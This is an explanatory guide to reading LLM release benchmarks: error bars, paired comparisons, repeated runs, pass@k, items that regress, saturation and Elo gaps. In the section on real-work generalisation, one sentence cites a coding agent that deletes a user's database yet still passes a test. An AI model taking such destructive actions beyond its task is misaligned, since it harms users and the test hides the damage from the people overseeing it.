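# How to judge whether benchmark gains across successive large language model releases generalise

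## What would it mean for a benchmark gain to generalise?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text, code or commands in response to instructions. Developers release new models every few weeks and compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, adds that the tasks stand for some wider capability. Readers of the score usually care about that capability. When a new model scores higher than an earlier one, the gain generalises if it also appears under conditions that the benchmark did not contain.

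### The numbers in a release table

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the version open to everyone, has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table comparing the new model on 14 benchmarks with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Three of these benchmarks are enough to show the main kinds of number in the table.

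| Benchmark | Kind of number | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Pass rate | 52.6% | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Tests and rubric combined | 32.4% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Rubric score | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Elo rating | 1669 | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

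A pass rate is the simplest of these. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific tasks. The model carries out each task by typing commands into a computer, and automatic tests check whether the result passes. A score of 74.6% means the model passed about 52 of the 70 tasks, up from about 37 for Fable 5.1.

The FrontierCode score is also a percentage, but it is calculated differently. Models have to make changes to real open-source software. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, each change is graded with automatic tests and a rubric (a written list of requirements), and a change that fails any "blocking" check scores zero. So a score of 49.1% doesn't necessarily mean that the model solved 49.1% of the tasks. A model could also gain a good deal by no longer failing one common blocking check, even if its code was otherwise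 not much better.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests models on office projects of the kind that take weeks. The projects come with thousands of source files, and the model must produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. The rubric score measures how much of a list of requirements the work meets. The Elo rating comes from graders comparing two models' work side by side, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

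On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 has the best rubric score, but Opus 5.5 has the best Elo rating. Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on the rubric but 189 points behind it on Elo. The rankings can differ because the Elo rating combines correctness with the quality of the analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports these parts separately. The Chinese model Kimi K3 meets 51% of the rubric, against 41.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its presentation rating is 1471, against 1660 for Sol. A buyer who needs correct figures could therefore reasonably choose a different model than someone who needs a slide deck.

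### What goes into a score

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to reading release announcements, treats a score as the joint output of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. Changing any one of these changes the score, often by a lot.

All four act on items, the individual tasks in a benchmark. In a creative-writing benchmark, an item might be to write a thousand-word story about a locksmith who has to break into a parent's house. An item from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that draws on real bug reports, describes an error that occurs when a user gives a statistics library true-or-false data, and the model must fix the library. Items in agentic benchmarks require many steps with tools in a computer environment. In one from Terminal-Bench, the model must install a particular version of a programming environment and resolve conflicts among a set of packages.

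A language model only takes in text or images and puts out text, so it cannot install anything by itself. The software around it, called the harness, passes on the instructions, runs the commands, returns the results and sometimes keeps notes. A harness with better tools can raise a score even if the model stays the same.

The setting that matters most for recent models is the token budget, which is the amount of text, counted in words or pieces of words, that a model may read and write while it attempts an item. Developers sell models with several levels of "effort", and higher levels use more tokens. Anthropic's table gives results at each model's highest available effort unless it notes otherwise, which can mean a lot of text. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens over the firm's whole set of benchmarks, against a median of 72.8 million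 for comparable models, and took about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. Higher scores do not always take more time, though. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a computer-use benchmark at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Scoring is easiest when a program can check the answer. No program can do that for the locksmith story, so a creative writing benchmark needs human readers or a judge model, which is a language model that grades or compares answers. Coding benchmarks can use judge models too, as FrontierCode does for its rubric. The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of grader. A model that meets nine of ten requirements on every item scores 90% if the rule counts requirements, but zero if the rule gives credit only for perfect answers.

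### Four senses in which a gain can hold

The least one can ask of a gain is that it survive repeated runs of the same items. Language models choose their words partly at random, and *Understanding AI Benchmarks* puts the effect of simply running a test again at several percentage points on some benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 132 FrontierCode items three times, but the 91 tasks of AA-Briefcase only once. (The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is the usual measure of this noise.)

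A stricter standard is that the gain should hold on new items of the same kind. OpenAI checked this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, so the gain held and grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. Both scores fell, but the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so we can't infer from the fall how much prior exposure had raised the original scores.

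A gain may also generalise to different tasks, and here Astra's results are very uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments, the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's own table shows a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, but only from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, which covers the life sciences. The Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis averages many benchmarks, rose from 60.9 to 61.2. Part of this unevenness is due to saturation, where a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. Sol already scored 94.6% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped from its index in September for that reason. But Astra also hardly improved on LifeSciBench, where a score of 60% left plenty of room to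 do so.

In the widest sense, a gain generalises if it carries over to real work, where nobody has written the tasks in advance and mistakes matter even if no test checks for them. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the user's database but still passes because it then returns correct code. Real work also includes many easy tasks on which a stronger model adds little. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, although it leads on nearly every row of Anthropic's table. He recommended it for long and difficult tasks. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it is broadly consistent with the table, whose benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems.

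A gain can pass one of these tests and fail the next. A model that has memorised the answers will repeat its high score on every run but lose it on new items. A model that has practised one format heavily may do well on new items in that format without improving at anything else. A flat score doesn't prove that nothing improved, because a model can get better at real work even when a benchmark is saturated and its score can't rise further.

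### Rival explanations of a higher score

When a new model scores higher, at least six things could be responsible:

- The model has more of the ability that the benchmark stands for.
- Chance favoured the new model, or went against the old one, on the day of the test.
- The testers changed the conditions, for instance the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts or the version of the benchmark.
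- The grading is faulty, so that wrong answers earn credit or right ones lose it, and the new model's answers happen to suit the errors better.
- The new model had already seen the items or their answers, in training or during the test (contamination).
- The developer trained the model on tasks much like the benchmark's, which raised the score by more than it raised the wider ability.

Several of these can be true of one gain. The practical question is usually how many of the points each one accounts for.

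The effect of changed test conditions is the easiest to demonstrate, because one can keep the model the same and see whether its score changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic's table lists 68.1% for the same model and benchmark. Fable 5.2's lead over Astra is therefore either 10 points or 6.5, depending on the figure used. The number of attempts can matter even more. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra's pass rate was 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. Comparing the second figure with another model's single-attempt score would inflate the gain by 11 points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, warns that choices like these arise at every stage of testing and make any two scores hard to compare.

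It is sometimes unclear which model took the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this problem in outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the first model in the Fable line. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, either the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead or the system refused, depending on how the tester had connected to it. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions. Both measurements are sensible, but a gain computed by comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other would mean very little.

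Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, appears to have faulty grading. The research organisation FutureHouse reviewed it in July 2025 and estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Anthropic's table still includes the benchmark, with a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

Targeted training is harder to judge than the others, because some of it is good engineering. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of routine business workflows, against 18.1% for Sol. If the training made the model better at business workflows in general, the gain is useful to customers. People in the industry complain about the other case, which they call "benchmaxxing". Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, defines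 it as training toward benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. The score goes up in both cases, so readers cannot tell them apart from a release table.

### What developers choose to show

All of this assumes that the reader has the relevant scores, but developers decide which ones to publish. Researchers manually recorded every benchmark in the primary announcements of 139 model releases from eleven prominent developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

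The count covers press releases and company blogs but not the longer technical documents, so it measures what developers advertise, and they may well have run other tests. The gains are still hard to check. An announcement usually lists the old model's score next to the new one's, which shows the reader one gain. If developers then stop reporting the benchmark, readers can't tell from the announcements whether the next model sustained the gain or whether a rival made the same progress. Developers had also built 36 of the benchmarks themselves, wholly or in part, and used them on their own models.

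Announcements also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one; others listed it under "reasoning", for example. The label matters because readers infer from it how widely the result is meant to apply. A gain in "reasoning" sounds as if it should extend to law or medicine, but LiveCodeBench contains only programming problems.

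Developers also change which benchmarks they report from one release to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, against 38.8% for GPT-5. The table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include GDPval. The Decoder's coverage of the Claude Fable 5 launch gave a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, but the Fable 5.2 table omits that benchmark. A developer may drop a benchmark because it is saturated, because someone has found errors in it, or because the new result was disappointing, and readers can't tell from the table which reason applies. Outside testers fill some of these gaps, though seldom with comparable numbers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 1853 on its own version of GDPval, but that is an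 Elo rating and can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's 70.9%.

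## Is the gain larger than chance?

A model's score varies from run to run. It also depends on which items the benchmark happens to contain, because some suit the model better than others. So when a new model scores higher than an old one, it may be because the new model had a lucky run or because the items happened to suit it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the ordinary statistics of experiments to this problem. Miller treats the items as a random sample from an endless pool of similar items. We want to know the model's average over the whole pool, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. On each item the model has some chance of success, perhaps 95% on an easy one and 20% on a hard one. The chance error in the score then has two parts:

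variance of the score = (variance of these chances across items + average run-to-run variance on an item) ÷ number of items

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding items shrinks both parts, but running the same items again shrinks only the second. If every item simply passes or fails and the model attempts it once, the expression reduces to

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

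where p is the pass rate and n the number of items. About 95% of the time, the pool average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score.

Chance variation from the choice of questions is easy to overlook because rerunning the test doesn't reveal it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, so that the two-question lead appears on every run, the standard error of each score is 5 questions. The lead is therefore very weak evidence about which model would do better on another 100 questions.

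### The error of a difference

Suppose a model solves 74.9% of the items in a 500-item coding benchmark, and its successor solves 80.9%. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.9 and 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points. The 6-point gain is 2.3 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. The successor is probably better, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the reported one.

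This calculation treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they attempted the same 500 items, and a paired comparison uses that by looking at what changed on each one. Say that 9% of the items (45) flip from failed to solved and 3% (15) flip from solved to failed. The standard error of the gain is then

√((0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 500) ≈ 1.5 points

and the interval narrows to between 3 and 9 points. The error falls because an item that both models find easy, or both find impossible, adds nothing to the difference between them. If the two models' successes were unrelated, about 35% of the items would flip and the paired error would be 2.6 points again.

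Release tables don't show how many items flipped. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, is that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. Here that is 1.9 points, which corresponds to about 19% of the items flipping. The 12% in the example is somewhat optimistic for a typical pair, but the gain would be clear at either rate.

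On a test of 90 items it would not be:

| Standard error, in points | 500 items | 90 items |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's pass rate (74.9%) | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Gain of 6 points, unpaired | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Gain of 6 points, paired (9% and 3% flip) | 1.5 | 3.6 |

With 90 items, even the paired interval runs from −1 to 13 points. Many agentic benchmarks are about this small. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, and Wang notes that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 and that its published error bars cover only the variation between runs. The 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science are enough to show that Claude Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1, since the gain is 22 points and its unpaired standard error is about 8. They are not enough to establish Fable 5.2's lead of 6.5 points over GPT-6 Astra, where the standard error is 7.6 points unpaired and about 5 by the rule of thumb. (These figures assume one run per task.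 Averaging several runs would make them smaller.)

Chance can also explain small differences between models on hard agentic tasks, even if nobody solves these tasks by guessing. Wang grants that a single solved open problem would be convincing, since the chance of success was close to zero beforehand. But once models solve a fair share of the tasks, a success is no longer surprising, and two models can differ by a few tasks simply because of which tasks the benchmark contains.

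In Miller's worked example, a paired test needs 969 items to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, assuming no variation between runs. With the run-to-run variation that Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, and one attempt per item, the test needs nearly 3,900 items, far more than most agentic benchmarks have.

All of these formulas also assume that the items are independent, which they often aren't. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, has the same problems in several languages, and the reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage. A model that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten questions about ten passages. Clustered standard errors correct for this by including how much the scores within each group vary together. When Miller applied them to results from Anthropic's models,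 the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and on DROP it tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Coding benchmarks may need the same correction if many of their items come from one software project.

### Repeated runs

Agents vary between runs because small differences early on lead to different actions later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to fix the same shortcoming in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens the model wrote were identical. In one run it then wrote that it would "search" for the relevant code, searched a single file, and ended up with a patch in the wrong place. In the other it wrote that it would "check" the source, searched a whole directory, and ended up with a working patch.

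Both runs used temperature 0, at which a model should always choose the most probable next token and so produce the same output each time. However, rounding differences in the hardware and software occasionally change a token. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further sources of variation outside the model, including ambiguous task descriptions, time limits and the rules for retrying a failed request.

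To measure how much scores vary between identical runs, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a true 5-point improvement 80% of the time takes two runs per model, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A gain of two or three points between two single runs could therefore easily be luck. However, these models averaged no more than 64%, and a model that solves nearly everything has less room to vary.

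The variation is also concentrated in certain tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks repeatedly, and its results changed on only about a quarter of them. Even so, 22% of the variation in recorded scores came from which run the testers had saved.

Averaging several runs per item makes a score less noisy. In one of Miller's examples, where item difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per item reduce the variance of a score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Averaging helps more in a paired comparison, where the choice of items often contributes little of the error. Wang compared two versions of one model during training on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error from the choice of items was about a sixth of that from variation between runs. Averaging 36 runs would therefore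 cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree with each other, but it is a poor way to reduce chance variation because the scores can then depend more heavily on which items the benchmark contains. On a true-or-false test, it can turn a model that is right 60% of the time on one item and 40% on another into one that is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. In an example from Miller, the variance across items triples.

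Repeated runs cannot reduce the error that comes from the choice of test items. The nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for a 2-point gain can show that one model is better at these 500 repairs. How well that result would hold on another 500 depends on the number and variety of the items tested.

### Three pass rates from the same runs

Once testers have several runs per item, they can summarise them in different ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the all-k-succeed rate, often written pass^k, is the chance that every one of them does. If a model solved an item in c of m runs, the usual estimates for that item are

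pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all k succeed = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all items. An item that a model solves in five of ten runs contributes 50% to pass@1, 99.6% to pass@5 and 0.4% to the all-five rate.

This can make a large difference to how a release looks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, with 20 attempts at each. A second model played the customer, and a program checked afterwards whether the company's records had changed in exactly the right way. Four successive OpenAI models scored as follows:

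| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |

From Sol to Astra, pass@1 fell by 3.6 points, only about 1.4 standard errors if one ignores the pairing. Pass@20 fell by almost 16 points and the all-20 rate more than doubled, both far outside the margin of error. Astra is much more predictable than Sol. It solved 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, against 82 for Sol, but it also failed 147 tasks every time, against 67. (The last column uses the estimate (c/20)^20, which is slightly more generous than the formula above because it gives some credit for tasks with 18 or 19 successes.) Li and colleagues ran the models at medium effort with at most 4,096 tokens per response, and Astra might do better with a higher token limit.

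Which column matters depends on how the model will be used. A programmer who can test five candidate patches and keep the one that works will care about pass@5. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs it to succeed every time, and on that measure Astra is clearly the better model despite its lower average. A developer can also make a new release look better by quoting its pass@k next to an older model's pass@1, so a fair comparison should use the same measure for both.

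Agents often solve a task on some attempts but not all. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores fall by a factor of two to three when a task must be solved in all three attempts rather than at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Sonnet model solved 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

It is less clear whether newer models are closing this gap. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task of two agentic benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but consistency between runs improved little. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5, so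 the study does not cover the later jump from Sol to Astra. That jump may be the start of a change, or it may be particular to those business tasks.

### Items that get worse

In the worked example, 15 of the 500 items went from solved to failed. One run per model is not enough to tell whether the new model was unlucky on those items or has become worse at them. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected enough runs to distinguish the two.

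The study covered three upgrades that a business customer of OpenAI might make: from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. The 900 items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. Each model attempted each item 50 times, with every setting the same except the model's name.

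Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse only if it met two criteria. The difference between the two sets of 50 results had to be statistically significant, after a correction to limit false alarms from testing hundreds of items at once. The success rate also had to change by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 70% to 50%.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
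|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

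In every row, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. The largest average gain was 7.3 points, on Omni-MATH, where 6% of items got reliably worse. Among the rows where the average rose, IFBench had the largest share of reliably worse items, 8.3%, with an average gain of 1.9 points.

Xu and Wu used a permutation test to check whether chance could have produced these shares. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole classification on the shuffled data. They did this 1,000 times to estimate what shares would appear if the model version made no difference. The 95th percentile of the shuffled share of "reliably changed" items was 0.0% in all nine rows, while the real shares ranged from 12% to 24%.

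Single runs would have been a poor guide to these changes. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 results at random for each model and item, and found 175 flips from right to wrong across the nine comparisons. Only 87 of these flips were on items that had reliably become worse. The procedure had found 202 such items, so the single runs also missed more than half of them. One result per model is too little data for any of the 457 reliable changes, in either direction, to reach statistical significance.

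The change in IFBench score also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The benchmark's official checker has a strict version and a loose one, which ignores certain superficial differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Sol followed the instructions about as well as before but got the exact format wrong more often. These errors hardly matter to a person reading the answer, but they may break software that expects a particular format.

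The exact shares will not hold everywhere. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models get right only some of the time, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. Their figures also cover only one company's models, and on Omni-MATH 6% means six items. But the basic finding is strong, and it means that a customer whose work resembles the items on which the models got worse can lose from an upgrade that raises the average score.

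### When the best models are too close to call

A benchmark can also lose its ability to detect gains when few items remain unsolved. Suppose a model scores 95% on 200 items, leaving ten unsolved. If its successor solves six of those but fails one that the old model solved, the score rises by 2.5 points, with a paired standard error of 1.3 points. The successor has halved the number of failures, but the gain still falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

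*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which later models may overcome. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test as an example in their slides on the study.

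Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error of that gap:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the standard error, the index is about 0.02. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study calls high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

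The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They treat a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82 (high saturation) with √500, or about 22, effective items, but 0.01 (low saturation) with all 500. When the researchers used the full number of items as a sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. It also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all scored about 30% would count as saturated too.

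Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, as expected from a formula in which more items mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items.

On a saturated benchmark, a gain of a point or two is as uninformative as a flat score. Saturation isn't always a flaw in the benchmark, because if the items are sound and the models solve nearly all of them, the models may have mastered the task.

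### What a significance test leaves open

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gain at least this large. If that would be rare, the gain is real, but any of the other explanations for a higher score could still account for it. Memorised answers, a larger token budget or a faulty grader can raise the score on every run, so more runs only make such a gain look more certain.

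The test also assumes a single comparison, chosen in advance. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has 14 benchmarks. If a new model were no better than its predecessor on any of 14 independent benchmarks, at least one would still show a significant gain at the usual threshold 30% of the time. The chance is higher if the developer tried many variants of the model and reported the best.

The test's result also applies only to items like those in the benchmark. If a benchmark consists of bug reports from a few well-known Python projects, its error bars apply to other bug reports of that kind. They don't show how the model would handle a different programming language or a task that arrives without a bug report. To find out why a score rose, researchers have to change one thing and measure again, as Xu and Wu did when they scored the same IFBench answers under a looser rule.

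## What does a jump in Elo points mean?

Elo ratings summarise many side-by-side comparisons of models' answers, and gains in Elo points can look very large next to gains in percentage points. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 116 points higher than Fable 5.1. But both models scored 1502 on November 22 on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers (Arena, 2026).

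### From points to win rates

A rating gap is another way of writing a win rate. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a comparison with B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

| Gap in points | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 51% |
| 60 | 59% |
| 116 | 66% |
| 192 | 75% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model with a 5-point Elo lead should win only slightly more than half of its comparisons, and one with a 192-point lead should still lose about one in four. Fable 5.2 should win about two in three AA-Briefcase comparisons against Fable 5.1.

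A win rate of p corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). A given rise in win rate adds more points the further the win rate is from 50%. Rising from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while rising from 90% to 99% adds 417.

The Elo system comes from chess and adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Arena used it at first but switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the ratings at once. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that started Arena, sets out the method. Each language model has a strength β, and

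P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying these strengths by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant converts them to the Elo scale, and the formula becomes the one given at the start. This is why many people still call the numbers Elo ratings.

The Bradley–Terry model can rank two language models that have never been compared directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that it assumes strengths are transitive, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C. It also assumes that chains of comparisons connect all the models, and that the recorded results are a fair sample of how each model performs.

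### What a rating is relative to

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. The organisers therefore have to set the level, for instance by assigning one model a chosen rating (the anchor). Fable 5.2's ratings of 1785 on AA-Briefcase and 1502 on Arena don't show that it is better at office work than at conversation, because the two levels are set separately. A model's rating can also change when the organisers change the anchor, even if the model stays the same.

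A model's Elo rating also depends on which opponents it faces, because a single number can't fully describe how it does against all of them. Suppose the current leader beats an old chatbot 75% of the time. A new model beats the same chatbot 90% of the time but only breaks even with the leader. The new model is 191 points better than the leader based on their results against the chatbot, but equal to it based on their direct meetings. The fitted gap will be somewhere in between, depending on how many comparisons of each kind the leaderboard has.

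Prompts have a similar effect. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat. In November 2026, no OpenAI model was in the top 15. The March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranked 101st, while GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from that December, ranked 108th. Everyday questions may be too easy to separate the two, or voters may prefer the older model's manner. Either way, a model can improve greatly at difficult work without gaining on this leaderboard.

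The mix of prompts also changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site started turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models in March 2026, and started counting the votes from these comparisons in May. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

Draws can change an Elo gap a great deal. Arena publishes its text leaderboard both with and without them. The table compares the top model with the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public in 2025.

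| | Top model | Released Maverick | Gap | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, draws counted | 1526 ± 10 | 1327 ± 4 | 199 | 76% |
| Arena, draws left out | 1550 ± 13 | 1278 ± 6 | 272 | 83% |

The gap grows by 73 points although the models are the same. About 23% of the top model's votes were draws, which pull its win rate towards 50% and so shrink the gap. If a model wins 83% of the decisive comparisons and each draw counts as half a win, its overall win rate is 0.77 × 83% + 0.23 × 50%, or about 75%, which corresponds to a gap of about 195 points. The votes from one-to-one chats contain no draws, because Arena discards chats in which the user declines to choose. Adding these votes should therefore widen the gaps between models' scores slightly.

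### Why a consistent judge produces large gaps

The size of a gap also depends on how consistently the judge chooses, and this is probably the main cause of oversized jumps. Imagine that a judge forms an impression of each answer, equal to its quality plus a random error, and picks the answer that made the better impression. Let d be the average difference in quality between the two models. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) of width s, then

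P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β_A − β_B = d/s. On the Elo scale,

rating gap ≈ 174 × d / s

Halving the noise s doubles the gap, even though the difference in quality d is the same:

| Noise in the judge's choices | Gap in points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| s | 60 | 59% |
| s/2 | 120 | 67% |
| s/4 | 240 | 80% |
| s/8 | 480 | 94% |

A judge with no noise at all would pick A every time, however slight its advantage, and the gap would be infinite.

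The noise includes everything other than the models' average quality that makes choices vary, such as differences in voters' tastes, careless votes, and unusually good answers from a weaker model. Thousands of strangers using their own prompts produce a lot of noise. A judge model that applies the same instructions to the same prompts probably produces much less, and testers can reduce it further by averaging several judgments of each pair, with four independent judgments halving the random error.

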